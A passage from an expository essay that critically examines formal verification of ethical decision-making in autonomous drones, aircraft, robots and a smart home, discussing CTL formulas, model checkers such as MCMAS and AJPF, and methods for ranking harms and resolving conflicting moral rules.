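The stadium case is harder to put into this form. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn point out that the aircraft might survive the collision, so nobody on board need be hurt. But the model allows only one consequence per action and has no probabilities, so the engineer has to account for that chance in a single integer. Once each action has an integer, the utilitarian principle permits the action with the higher one, while do-no-harm permits neither action if both integers are negative.

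The article's formulas for these two dilemmas, numbered 9 and 10, concern two special states, one in which the drone evaluates consequences and another in which it sets out which actions are permitted and why. All formulas from here on are the article's own unless marked as illustrations, but the names in them omit the tags that show which team an agent belongs to.

- (9) AG(UAV1_EvaluateDropoutConsequencesSet1 → AX(UAV1_ExplainDropoutActionsSet1))
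- (10) AG(UAV1_EvaluateBatteryLowCrashInFootballStadiumConsequencesSet1 → AX(UAV1_ExplainBatteryLowCrashInFootballStadiumActionsSet1))

Each formula requires a particular evaluation to be followed immediately by the matching list of actions. AX fits because the two states are consecutive in the drone's program, whereas AF would allow other states in between. Similar formulas cover the other sets of consequences.

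Formulas 9 and 10 contain no utilities and no term for a crash. According to Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, the evaluation and explanation states "do not alter the behavior of any human or machine agent". The formulas therefore test whether the drone's explanation matches its evaluation, but do not constrain what it does next. A requirement on the drone's actions could be written, for example, as AG(UAV1_ExplainDropoutActionsSet1 → AX did_permitted), where "did_permitted" is true only in states that the drone reaches by an action from the set named in the formula.

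The intruder case has a different kind of formula:

- (24) AG(UAV1_IntruderAboveSafeAlt → AX(UAV1_EmergencyAvoid))

Formula 24 requires the drone to begin emergency avoidance in the next state if it detects an intruder or flies above the safe altitude. AX is a sensible choice because AF would only require the drone to act eventually, which may be too late. But the dilemma as described begins after evasive action has failed, so the formula doesn't help the drone choose between the intruder, the infrastructure and the altitude limit.

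### Who has control

The remaining dilemmas are about how to divide authority between people and machines. To resolve them, the engineer mostly writes the answer directly into the evolution functions instead of deriving it from utilities.

When the first drone loses contact, the silver commander has to stop the second drone and find it a new task. Eight formulas of the form AG(trigger → AX(response)) describe this sequence. In them, SC stands for the silver commander and PA for the planning agent.

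| No. | Trigger | Response in every next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UAV1_CommunicationDropout | SC_CommandToStopUAVs |
| 2 | SC_CommandToStopUAVs | UAV2_Standby and SC_ReplanRoutesRequest |
| 3 | SC_ReplanRoutesRequest | SC_ReplanRoutesRequestAllowed |
| 4 | SC_ReplanRoutesRequestAllowed | SC_ReplanRoutes |
| 5 | SC_ReplanRoutes | PA_CheckCommanderStatus |
| 6 | PA_CheckCommanderStatus | PA_PlanRouteAllowed |
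| 7 | PA_PlanRouteAllowed | PA_PlanRoute |
| 8 | PA_PlanRoute | UAV2_MoveTowardsTask |

AX makes any delay or skipped stage a violation. If all eight formulas are true, then on every path the second drone is on its way to a new task exactly eight steps after the first loses contact.

This is more than Abeywickrama and Ramchurn say they want. In their description, the silver commander may replan only if the second drone is not in emergency avoidance or low on battery, and the planning agent may plan only if the bronze commander isn't flying that drone by hand. Formulas 3 and 6 mention neither condition. They require permission to follow every request and every check. A model that always gave permission, even in an emergency, would satisfy them, while a model that sometimes refused would not. The definitions of the atomic statements could contain the missing conditions, for instance if SC_ReplanRoutesRequest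 were true only when the second drone is free. Otherwise the restriction needs a formula of its own, such as this illustration:

AG((SC_ReplanRoutesRequest ∧ (UAV2_EmergencyAvoid ∨ UAV2_BatteryLow)) → AX ¬SC_ReplanRoutesRequestAllowed)

#### Taking manual control

A bronze commander (BC in the formulas) may ask to fly a drone by hand. The drone should refuse if it is in an emergency or its battery is too low. The commander's evolution function checks whether the drone is performing any of the actions that belong to those states. The formulas are:

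- (11) AG(BC1_ManualControlRequest → AX(BC1_ManualControlAllowed))
- (12) AG(BC1_ManualControlAllowed → AX(BC1_ManualControl))

Formula 11 has the same gap as formulas 3 and 6. Formula 12 can also clash with formula 24. If the drone climbs above the safe altitude in the same step that the commander receives permission, formula 12 requires manual control in the next state, and formula 24 requires emergency avoidance. If the model satisfies both, the commander takes the controls just as the drone starts its emergency manoeuvre, which the rule seems meant to prevent.

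An engineer could check for this with EF(BC1_ManualControlAllowed ∧ UAV1_IntruderAboveSafeAlt), which is true if the two conditions can coincide. AG ¬(BC1_ManualControl ∧ UAV1_EmergencyAvoid) would directly prohibit manual control during emergency avoidance. Both formulas are illustrations. Formulas 12 and 24 and this prohibition can all be true only if the two triggers never coincide, by the argument about conflicting duties in the previous section.

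Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use the knowledge operators in two further requirements. Whenever the drone is in emergency avoidance, the bronze commander should know that manual control is unavailable (formula 25), and this should be common knowledge in the whole group (formula 26), meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But the trigger in both formulas is BC1_ManualControlRequest, not the emergency, so they apply only once the commander has asked for control. A commander who already knew that control was unavailable would have had little reason to ask for it.

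#### Crashing into the team's own hangar

In another dilemma, a failing drone can reach only two crash sites. One is the team's hangar, which contains aircraft and critical equipment, and the other is a public car park full of vehicles. The drone can rank the sites by an ethical principle, but the silver commander may know things about the hangar that the drone doesn't. The model therefore gives the commander a veto:

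- (13) AG(UAV1_EvaluateCrashIntoCriticalPersonalAssets → AX(UAV1_RequestSilverCommanderAuthorizationToCrash))
- (14) AG(UAV1_RequestSilverCommanderAuthorizationToCrash → AX(SC_AuthorizeDecisionToCrashIntoCriticalPersonalAssets or SC_RejectDecisionToCrashIntoCriticalPersonalAssets))
- (15) AG(SC_AuthorizeDecisionToCrashIntoCriticalPersonalAssets → AX(UAV1_CrashCrashIntoCriticalPersonalAssets))
- (16) AG(SC_RejectDecisionToCrashIntoCriticalPersonalAssets → AX(UAV1_CrashIntoCarPark))

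With AX, the commander has exactly one step to decide. The invented drone in the previous section could wait forever for an answer, but formula 14 rules this out by assumption. If a real commander took longer to decide than the time one step of the model represents, the formula would be false of the real team. None of the four formulas covers a commander who doesn't answer.

The four formulas also don't forbid a crash into the hangar without permission. They describe what follows a request, an approval or a refusal, and a drone that skipped the request could still satisfy them. An illustrative formula for the missing prohibition is

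¬E[¬authorized U (hangar_crash ∧ ¬authorized)],

which means that no path reaches a crash into the hangar without an authorization at or before that point.

The ethical problem is that the commander can protect the team's property at the expense of the people whose cars are outside, who have no say. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave open whether a drone should hand over the decision to someone with such an interest in it, but under the formulas the commander decides.

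#### Keeping quiet

The last dilemma is between drones of different teams. The first drone asks the third, which belongs to the other team, for its status, such as its availability and route. The third drone may want to withhold this information, either for privacy or to benefit its own commander. The rule in the model is that it must answer if the drone asking is in flight, but may conceal its status if that drone is on the ground, where there is less danger. The formula is:

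- (17) AG(UAV1_RequestUAVStatus → AX(UAV3_ProvideUAVStatus))

Two drones in the same airspace need to know about each other quickly, so AX is again a reasonable choice. The formula has no term for flight, so the definition of the request has to include it. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn say they could also have modelled this case as an ethical dilemma, in which both the utilitarian and the do-no-harm principle would forbid lying. If withholding information counts as lying, then whether a drone may withhold it from a drone on the ground seems to depend on which type of dilemma the engineer chooses.

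### General safety rules

AF appears in only two of the article's numbered formulas, which concern launching and landing. The formula for launching is:

- (18) AG(SC_CommandToLaunch → AF(UAV1_Launch) and (UAV2_Launch))

Formula 19 is the same with "Land" in place of "Launch". Both drones are meant to launch at some point after the command, and AF leaves the time open. As printed, however, the launch formula has only the first drone inside the AF, so it requires the second to be launching at the moment of the command. The intended requirement is AG(SC_CommandToLaunch → (AF UAV1_Launch ∧ AF UAV2_Launch)). Putting both drones inside a single AF would require them to be launching at the same time.

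The other safety rules use AX.

| No. | Trigger | Response in every next state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Env_PreFlightRisky (strong wind, heavy rain or poor visibility) | UAVs_OnGround |
| 21 | UAV1_UAV2_RoutesConflict | Env_RouteConflict |
| 22 | UAV1_NoFlyZoneAtRoute or UAV2_NoFlyZoneAtRoute | Env_NoFlyZoneAtRoute |
| 23 | UAV1_NoFlyZoneEntry or UAV2_NoFlyZoneEntry | Env_NoFlyZoneEntry |

In formula 20, AG and AX together have the effect of "until". While the weather stays risky, the drones must be on the ground in each next state, so they can't take off until the risk has passed. In formulas 21 to 23, the required response is to notify the silver commander. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn give "do not enter a no-fly zone" as an example of a safety rule, but formula 23 only requires that the commander be notified when a drone has entered one. As an illustration, the prohibition itself would be AG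 ¬(UAV1_NoFlyZoneEntry ∨ UAV2_NoFlyZoneEntry).

Of the 26 numbered requirements, 22 have the form AG(trigger → AX response), two use AF and two use knowledge operators. None has the basic safety form AG ¬bad, so the list has no formula for "a drone never hits a person". In the stadium example, such a formula might well be false whatever the drone did.

Two fairness constraints (numbered 27 in the article) require the first two drones to be moving towards a task infinitely often. They exclude paths on which either drone stays on the ground for ever, so they assume part of what formula 18 is meant to establish. Unless the model returns a crashed drone to its mission, they also exclude every path on which either of these drones crashes, which would make formulas 15 and 16 vacuously true.

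### Why the number of states grows so fast

Each new agent multiplies the number of possible joint states. If each of 11 agents had 5 local states, there would be up to 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 joint states. A twelfth agent of the same kind would raise this to about 244 million. With 50 local states each, the 11 agents would have up to 50¹¹, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁸, joint states.

The model of the two rescue teams is much larger still. MCMAS counted 7.0072 × 10³⁸ reachable joint states in a run that included 31 formulas and took 9.521 seconds. To produce that many joint states, the agents must average at least about 3,400 local states each (geometric mean). A local state includes the values of all the agent's variables, so an agent with only 12 yes-or-no variables can have up to 4,096 local states.

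Visiting so many states one at a time would take a computer about 2 × 10²² years, even at a billion states per second. MCMAS uses binary decision diagrams, each of which represents a whole set of states as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the variables and stores repeated parts only once. Each round of the fixed-point procedures described earlier operates on these diagrams instead of individual states.

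A diagram's size depends on how regular the set is, so a huge set can have a tiny diagram. For example, 129 yes-or-no variables have 2¹²⁹ combinations, or about 6.8 × 10³⁸, which is close to the number of states in the rescue model. The diagram for the set of all these combinations is a single node, because every combination is in the set and no variable has to be checked.

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn conclude from the state count that their model scales. The run shows that MCMAS can handle this model easily, but it is weaker evidence about larger teams, since a different pattern of interaction between the agents could produce a much larger diagram from fewer states. Running times for models with increasing numbers of agents would be better evidence. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also write that other model checkers, such as SMV and Spin, can take longer, but they cite an earlier paper for this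 and don't report running the rescue model on those tools.

### Traces and simulations as explanations

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use two features of MCMAS to show the engineer why the model allows or forbids an action. When a formula is false, MCMAS can draw the counterexample as a graph of states, with each arrow labelled by the joint action. The engineer can also step through the model by choosing an initial state and then a successor at each step. In an ethical dilemma, the simulation displays the permitted actions, the forbidden actions, the reasons for forbidding them and the principle applied.

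The paper's counterexample comes from the hangar dilemma. The failed formula required the silver commander to authorize the crash into the hangar, but in the trace the commander refuses. The refusal can't violate formulas 13 to 16, because formula 14 explicitly allows it. The formula seems to have failed because it required approval, while the model lets the commander veto the crash.

A trace like this works well for finding a mismatch between a formula and a model. The engineer can see which joint actions led to the refusal and then decide whether to change the formula or the model. The trace is much less useful for judging the crash morally, because it does not show why the commander refused or whether the car park was the better site.

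The engineer supplies the reasons the simulation shows by writing the utilities, the pairing of consequences with actions and the explanation states into the ISPL file. If the engineer has undervalued the danger to the aircraft, those reasons will contain the same error. A simulated run also follows only one path, so it can't establish a formula that begins with AG.

Their article also cites a survey by Miller of more than 250 publications, which found that people want contrastive explanations, which address why one thing happened instead of another. A single trace doesn't do that. An engineer could get closer by changing one utility at a time, rerunning the model and noting which change reverses the verdict. In the stadium case, this would show how much worse the collision with the aircraft has to look before the drone should choose the stadium.

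The study doesn't establish whether the explanations help anyone. The engineer who builds the model also judges, by looking at the results, whether it has resolved the dilemma correctly. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge that this may not be the best arrangement and that they lack a strong metric. They also expect that answers in ordinary language would serve end users better, and they leave tests with users to future work.

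A later study co-written by Ramchurn did test output from a formal model on people. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) asked 60 participants to deliver parcels with a simulated swarm of drones. The human-swarm teams performed better when participants received estimated completion times for the number of drones deployed than when they did not. This result doesn't carry over directly to traces from a moral dilemma, because the participants received forecasts for a delivery task. A similar experiment could test whether engineers find more mistakes in a model of a dilemma when they have the trace.

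### A right choice or a rule followed

In an invented example, an engineer assigns a utility of −20 to crashing into the stadium and −5 to colliding with the aircraft. Under the utilitarian principle, the drone then flies towards the aircraft. If the engineer swaps the numbers, it flies into the crowd. Formula 10 is true in both cases, as long as the file still pairs each evaluation with its explanation. If the swap means that the evaluation named in the formula never occurs, the formula is vacuously true. Checking the formula therefore can't show whether the engineer ranked the harms well.

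The same applies to the rules about authority. If formulas 13 to 16 are true, the drone asks for permission to hit the hangar and obeys the answer. The formulas would also be true if the commander always sacrificed the car park to save a cheap piece of equipment.

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn recognise that the choice of utilities can be biased, and they propose basing the comparisons on codes of conduct and safety regulations for drones. The engineer can then cite a public document to support the choice, which I think is better than relying on private judgement. But somebody still has to use judgement to turn a written code into integers and to rank harms that the code doesn't compare.

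They also considered a deontological approach, which concerns obligations and permissions, and a virtue-based one, which concerns qualities such as courage. They preferred to weigh consequences, partly because MCMAS and its language suit that approach better. Their formulas nevertheless read like duties, since nearly all require a particular response to a particular event. They suggest that a deontological version could list the actions permitted or required in each state, which would be a fairly small change from these formulas.

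A more basic limitation is that the engineer has to know every situation, action and consequence in advance. The utilities are fixed at design time, and MCMAS can't verify a component that learns. The study doesn't cover dilemmas between two people, such as commanders who give opposing orders, and its drones exist only in the model. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which Abeywickrama later wrote with seven colleagues, studies a swarm that works in a public cloakroom. It combines formal verification with simulation and trials on real robots so that each method can corroborate the others. This can reveal where a model differs from the real robots, but an accurate model can still contain a bad ranking of harms.

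Asking the people affected may not be enough to get the ranking right. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that eliciting values from stakeholders cannot guarantee that a machine-ethics system is correct, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They ask what properties such a system should have. Both had earlier worked with colleagues to verify programs that choose the least bad of an aircraft's available plans. That verification covers the choice of plan itself.

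## An aircraft, a robot and a smart home: proving that the least bad option is chosen

An engineer can't write "the machine chooses correctly" as a formula when people disagree about the right answer to a dilemma. Dennis and Fisher therefore look for requirements that don't depend on settling the disagreement, and describe two kinds from their own work. An implementation property means the program follows the ethical theory its designers gave it, usually by always choosing the option the theory ranks as least unethical. A scenario property means the program chooses a particular action in a particular situation, such as evacuating a house during a fire.

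A program may follow a terrible ranking of harms perfectly, or it may pass every scenario test because of a rule that would do damage elsewhere. Dennis and Fisher compare the difference between following the ranking and passing the tests to the engineers' distinction between building the system correctly (verification) and building the correct system (validation).

### Ranking an aircraft's options

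Dennis and Fisher define an ethical policy as a finite set of principles with a total order of how bad it is to violate each one. Any two principles can therefore be compared, though violating them may be equally bad. For an uncrewed aircraft, they use four principles. The one that is worst to violate forbids harming people. After it, in order, come the principles against harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. Every policy also contains a dummy principle that nothing can violate, so that a plan with no violations ranks above all others.

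These principles are too general to apply directly. Moving ten metres to the left may hit somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore give each phase of flight its own list of concrete concerns, each ranked with a whole number, where higher is worse. The agent, the program that makes the aircraft's high-level decisions, compares two plans by the worst concern that each risks violating. If these are equally bad, it compares the next worst, and so on.

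In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

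The field with people is the worst choice because of its 5. The other two sites tie at 4, and the 3 for objects on the ground breaks the tie in favour of the road. The detailed list makes this possible. Dennis and Fisher's later account of an emergency landing uses only the four general principles. There, the power lines and the road both violate only the rule about property, so the policy can't choose between them.

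Under this order, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single worse one. The agent also considers only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or how severe the violation would be. A small chance of hitting one person counts the same as a near-certain collision with a crowd, and either counts as worse than certain damage to a power line. The integer utilities in the rescue teams' model could have expressed such differences. Ranks are easier to agree on than utilities, but they give the agent less information to act on.

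The ranking applies only in unusual circumstances. The agent's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft, and Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical. If no plan applies, or a plan has failed, the agent requests new ones from a separate planning program. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns that plan might violate, and the agent picks the least unethical plan it has not yet tried. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's output by hand for each scenario.

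### Checking what the agent believes

Dennis and colleagues verified the agent's choices in a scenario where another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps matching the manoeuvre. The planner then offers three plans:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2)
- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4)
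- make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the 500-foot rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3) and hitting an aircraft (4)

The agent tries them in that order. The researchers checked four formulas, one for each concern. With φ₄ for the concern about hitting an aircraft, □ for "always" and B for "the agent believes", the last of them is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄])).

This formula means that whenever the agent believes its selected plan risks hitting an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan does. The other three formulas replace φ₄ with a lesser concern and use a longer list of concerns that are at least as bad. All four formulas were true when the intruder could appear or vanish at any point and each plan could succeed or fail. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

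The four formulas are weaker than the order on plans. Suppose the agent made the emergency landing before it tried to return to base. All four formulas would still be true, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though returning to base ranks higher. Dennis and colleagues write that further formulas of the same type could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

#### Running the program instead of a model

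These checks used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for programs that store explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A "belief" is a statement in the program's memory, such as "the brakes have failed". AJPF runs the agent program itself, whereas NuSMV and MCMAS work on a description of the system that an engineer writes. It runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine, which records every choice and later backtracks to try the alternatives. A monitoring program follows each run and looks for a sequence of states that would violate the formula.

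This removes the risk that the program differs from its model, but it is slow. Fisher and Dennis say in *Verifiable Autonomy* that AJPF checks typically take minutes or hours, compared with seconds for a tool such as NuSMV.

AJPF's formulas use linear time, with five extra operators for what an agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I) and did last (A), and for what is perceptible in its environment (P). The letters A and G therefore don't have their CTL meanings. If the labels on each state include the agent's beliefs, the formula about hitting an aircraft can be translated into CTL. The translation, which is not in the source, is

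AG(believes_risk_of_hitting_aircraft → believes_all_untried_plans_risk_it).

It is a safety property, so it needs no AF. The same researchers also proved that a robot always reaches its target, which can likewise be translated as AF at_target. Formulas this simple mean the same in linear and branching time, as does the AG–AF form discussed earlier.

The belief operator limits the proofs to what the agent believes. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) explain that they replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, which requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. They argue that a guarantee about the world would need many assumptions about how the world behaves, hidden deep in a model. They prefer to give the agent every possible combination of inputs and check what it decides. The abstract of *Formal verification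 of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". All the formulas can therefore hold even if the planner overlooks people in a field and the aircraft lands on them.

The proofs also don't depend on the ranking being sensible, as a slip in the 2013 aircraft article shows. In another of its scenarios, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off, and the agent can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or go straight on towards a crewed aircraft. The text gives damage to the aircraft itself rank 1 and a collision with the crewed aircraft rank 4, so the agent turns left. The program listing reverses the ranks. If the agent used those ranks and still treated higher ones as worse, it would head for the crewed aircraft, which would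 be the least unethical plan under its policy. The listing for the intruder scenario has the ranks in the right order, so the slip doesn't affect the four verified formulas.

Dennis and Fisher tested the ranking itself with a scenario property. They gave the aircraft every combination of four landing sites, including an empty field, and checked, for example, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. This catches a reversed ranking, but only if someone thinks of a scenario in which the reversal matters.

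### A robot, a hole and Asimov's laws

A robot can make the best available choice at every step and still fail to protect people. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled a robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk into it. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could save people by getting in their way, since a collision counted as less harmful than a fall.

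Besides running the robot on the grid, the researchers checked its decision component in isolation. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which might lead to a person or the robot falling into the hole or colliding with something. These four outcomes can combine in 16 ways for one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 ways for all four actions. AJPF showed that the component selected an action it predicted would end with a person in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action.

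But on the grid, the second person fell into the hole with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to a far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its goal. The hole then lay between the robot and the second person. The two results are compatible because the component simulates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when an action that looks harmless now will leave only bad options later. A proof that the robot picks the least bad option in every reachable state therefore doesn't show that it avoids states with only bad options.

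Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics provided a fuller test. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used the laws in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* because they are simple and well known, but did not endorse them. One known weakness is that the laws offer no way to choose between two people in danger when the robot can save only one.

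The experiments used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person walking towards a dangerous object. Before acting, the other robot simulates each task it might carry out. If the person seems to be heading for danger, it adds three tasks to intercept them at different points on their path. It compares tasks first by the person's distance from danger, then by how close the robot gets to its objective, and then by its own distance from danger. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both are good enough, which for the person's safety meant keeping them at least 1.5 metres from danger in the experiments. Setting such a threshold is an ethical choice, and Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own safety could make it more prone to self-preservation.

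Dennis and Fisher report that, for the verification, the researchers replaced the simulations with an environment that supplied every possible ranking of two or three candidate tasks. Under each law, either one task in a pair was preferable or the two were equal. If the comparisons vary independently, two tasks give 3³ = 27 combinations and three tasks give 3⁹ = 19,683. Using AJPF, the researchers proved, for instance, that if the robot selected a task that violated the third law, all the other tasks violated the first or the second. "Violated" must be comparative here, because the environment only ranks tasks against one another. If the robot rejects a task that would have been safer for itself, that task must have been worse under the first or second law.

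This result has two gaps. First, AJPF ran a Java model generated from the robot's Python program, not the program itself. Bremner and colleagues recommend developing a checker for Python where full assurance is needed. Second, the requirement applies only if the robot selects a task. The robot's rule picks a task that is preferable to all the others, so if the preferences run in a circle, it selects nothing and the requirement is vacuously true. Real distances can't produce a circle, but an environment that varies each comparison freely can. A designer could, for example, add AG(tasks_available → AF task_selected), which requires that whenever tasks are available, one is eventually selected.

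### A fire in a smart home

Dennis and Fisher's third case is about a set of rules that looked reasonable and led a house to leave people in a fire. The house used a program called Juno, which can apply several ethical theories. The theory in this case was the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad consequences. Juno permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

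1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

In condition 4, one consequence is a means to another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first.

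In the example, a fire breaks out when it is dark. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can see only if the lights are on, they leave only if they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, and they are safe only if they leave. The designers gave "lights on" a utility of −1, because lighting uses resources, and "people safe" a utility of +10. No other utilities are listed, so all others count as zero here. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and the intended consequence of attempting an evacuation is that people leave the house.

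The right answer is surely to do both. The utilities add up to −1 + 10 = 9, so condition 5 holds, but Juno classified the action as impermissible. Dennis and Fisher attribute this to condition 4. Without the lights nobody could see, leave or be safe, so a negative consequence is a means to a positive one. Any negative utility for the lights, even −0.001, would have had the same effect.

With the printed figures, conditions 2 and 3 fail as well as condition 4. Condition 2 fails because "lights on" is an intended consequence with a negative utility. Condition 3 fails because the only intended consequences are "lights on", at −1, and "people leave the house", at 0. "People safe", at +10, is not listed as intended. The printed example simplifies the original model, which may not have had all these faults. If the option of doing both has the intended consequences of its two parts, applying the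 five conditions to each option gives the following results.

| Option | Total utility | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation attempt | +9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Lights only | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Evacuation attempt only | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 3, 5 |

The theory permits no option, so it gives the house no guidance. The do-no-harm principle had the same problem in the drone dilemmas where every choice does some harm, but the house has a good option.

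The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to resolve the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on. This repairs conditions 2 and 4 by moving the −1 off the chain that leads to safety, since people would still get out if the lights used no power. Condition 3 still fails on the printed figures unless "people safe" is also listed as an intended consequence of the evacuation attempt. With both changes, turning on the lights and evacuating meets all five conditions, and the total is still 9.

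The repair is a little uncomfortable, because the house uses the same amount of power in both versions. Whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect now depends on how the designer divides events into variables, and a designer could excuse a much more serious harm in the same way.

#### Why approval of the rules is not enough

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that a system still needs verification even when the people affected have approved its rules. One response to moral disagreement is to ask those people for their values, write these down as explicit rules and have them approve the result. This is meant to make the system correct by construction. Each line of the smart home model looks reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved it without noticing that the house would fail to evacuate. The designers themselves missed this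 because they had not fully understood the conditions of the doctrine.

A single example can't show how often this happens, but it refutes the claim that approval guarantees correctness. Dennis and Fisher don't mention the failures of conditions 2 and 3 even in their account of what went wrong, which strengthens the argument and suggests that reading rules is a poor way to find out what they imply together.

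A scenario property is easier for people to judge. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always chooses to evacuate when there is a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. An illustrative CTL version is AG(fire → AX evacuation_attempt). Someone who knows nothing about double effect can approve this requirement, and a checker can then test the rules against it.

Scenario properties cover only the situations someone has thought of, and they can go out of date if a system learns its users' values after installation. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios and flag any user preferences that seem contrary to ordinary ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) builds on the aircraft work and proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

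### Checking agent programs against CTL

AJPF's formulas use linear time, but CTL can also be checked on agent programs. Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, do this for vGOAL, a language for programming autonomous agents. Their tool explores all the states a program can reach and writes them out as a graph in the input language of NuSMV, a fast existing model checker, which then checks the CTL formulas. The tool computes each next state with the same code that runs the program, so the graph should match the program's real behaviour. AJPF deals with the mismatch between program and model differently.

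Yang and Holvoet tried the tool on 30 scenarios with up to three delivery robots. The number of states grew more with extra robots than with extra deliveries, and eventually levelled off. Building the graph took most of the time, so a faster checker would not have helped much. With the original method, building time grew with both the number of states and the number of goals, but an improved method made it proportional to the number of states alone.

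The tool generates two types of requirement. The safety requirements have the form AG ¬bad. The requirements that Yang and Holvoet call liveness check only that some error-free path leads to a terminal state, where the robots have completed their goals. In CTL, this is E[¬error U terminal], which is much weaker than AF terminal.

The delivery robots have no ethical rules. To check the least-unethical property in vGOAL, a programmer would have to make the agent store the concerns each option violates, as the aircraft agent does. NuSMV could then directly test the AG translation above.

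## Turning an order of moral rules into properties

Dennis and Fisher's aircraft ranks its plans in flight, each time it has to choose. In 2016, Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon proposed that a designer could instead work out in advance what a ranking implies for every situation, write the result as properties that don't mention the ranking, and prove that the agent satisfies them. *Formal Raising*, which Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump published in 2026, keeps the ranking in the running system and uses it to compare actions.

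### From conflicting rules to invariants

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish moral rules from ethical rules. A moral rule marks states as good or bad in a given context. In their example, a self-driving car has a rule of caution that limits its speed on ice to 30 km/h and a rule of respect for other drivers that requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. On an icy motorway, the car can't obey both. An ethical rule settles such conflicts by putting the moral rules in order, and the order may depend on the circumstances. For example, caution might normally come first, but respect might come first when the car is on its way to a hospital.

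Verification tools test whether a property is always true, and an agent with conflicting rules has to break one of them sometimes. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, call this the main obstacle they want to remove. Their method, which is the same in both articles, replaces the moral rules with weaker properties that can all be true together. Suppose rule 1 applies in context w₁ and restricts a variable V to the set of values S₁, while rule 2 applies in context w₂ and restricts V to S₂. If rule 1 has priority, the agent must satisfy three properties:

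1. w₁ → V ∈ S₁
2. (¬w₁ ∧ w₂) → V ∈ S₂
3. (w₁ ∧ w₂ ∧ S₁ ∩ S₂ ≠ ∅) → V ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂

Rule 1 must hold wherever it applies. Rule 2 must hold where rule 1 doesn't apply, and also where both apply and some value satisfies both. Each property is an invariant, meaning it must be true in every reachable state, so its CTL version starts with AG.

No speed satisfies both rules on an icy motorway, so if caution ranks first, the car must stay at or below 30 km/h. If the limit on ice were 90 km/h, the third property would require a speed between 80 and 90 km/h.

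The second property matters in a version of the trolley problem from *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017). An agent can switch a trolley to another track. Rule 1 requires the agent to switch if more people are on the current track than on the other, and rule 2 forbids switching if anybody is on the other track. If rule 1 comes first, the agent switches when there are five people on the current track and one on the other. With one person on each track, rule 1 doesn't apply, so rule 2 applies and the trolley stays on course. If rule 2 came first, the agent would never switch to an occupied track.

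The designer has to carefully define the circumstances in which each order applies. If caution comes first "always" and respect comes first "on the way to a hospital", both orders apply to a car driving to a hospital on an icy motorway. The first property then requires a speed of at most 30 km/h and at least 80 km/h, a contradiction like the one between the drone's AX duties. If no order covers a situation, the method generates no properties for it.

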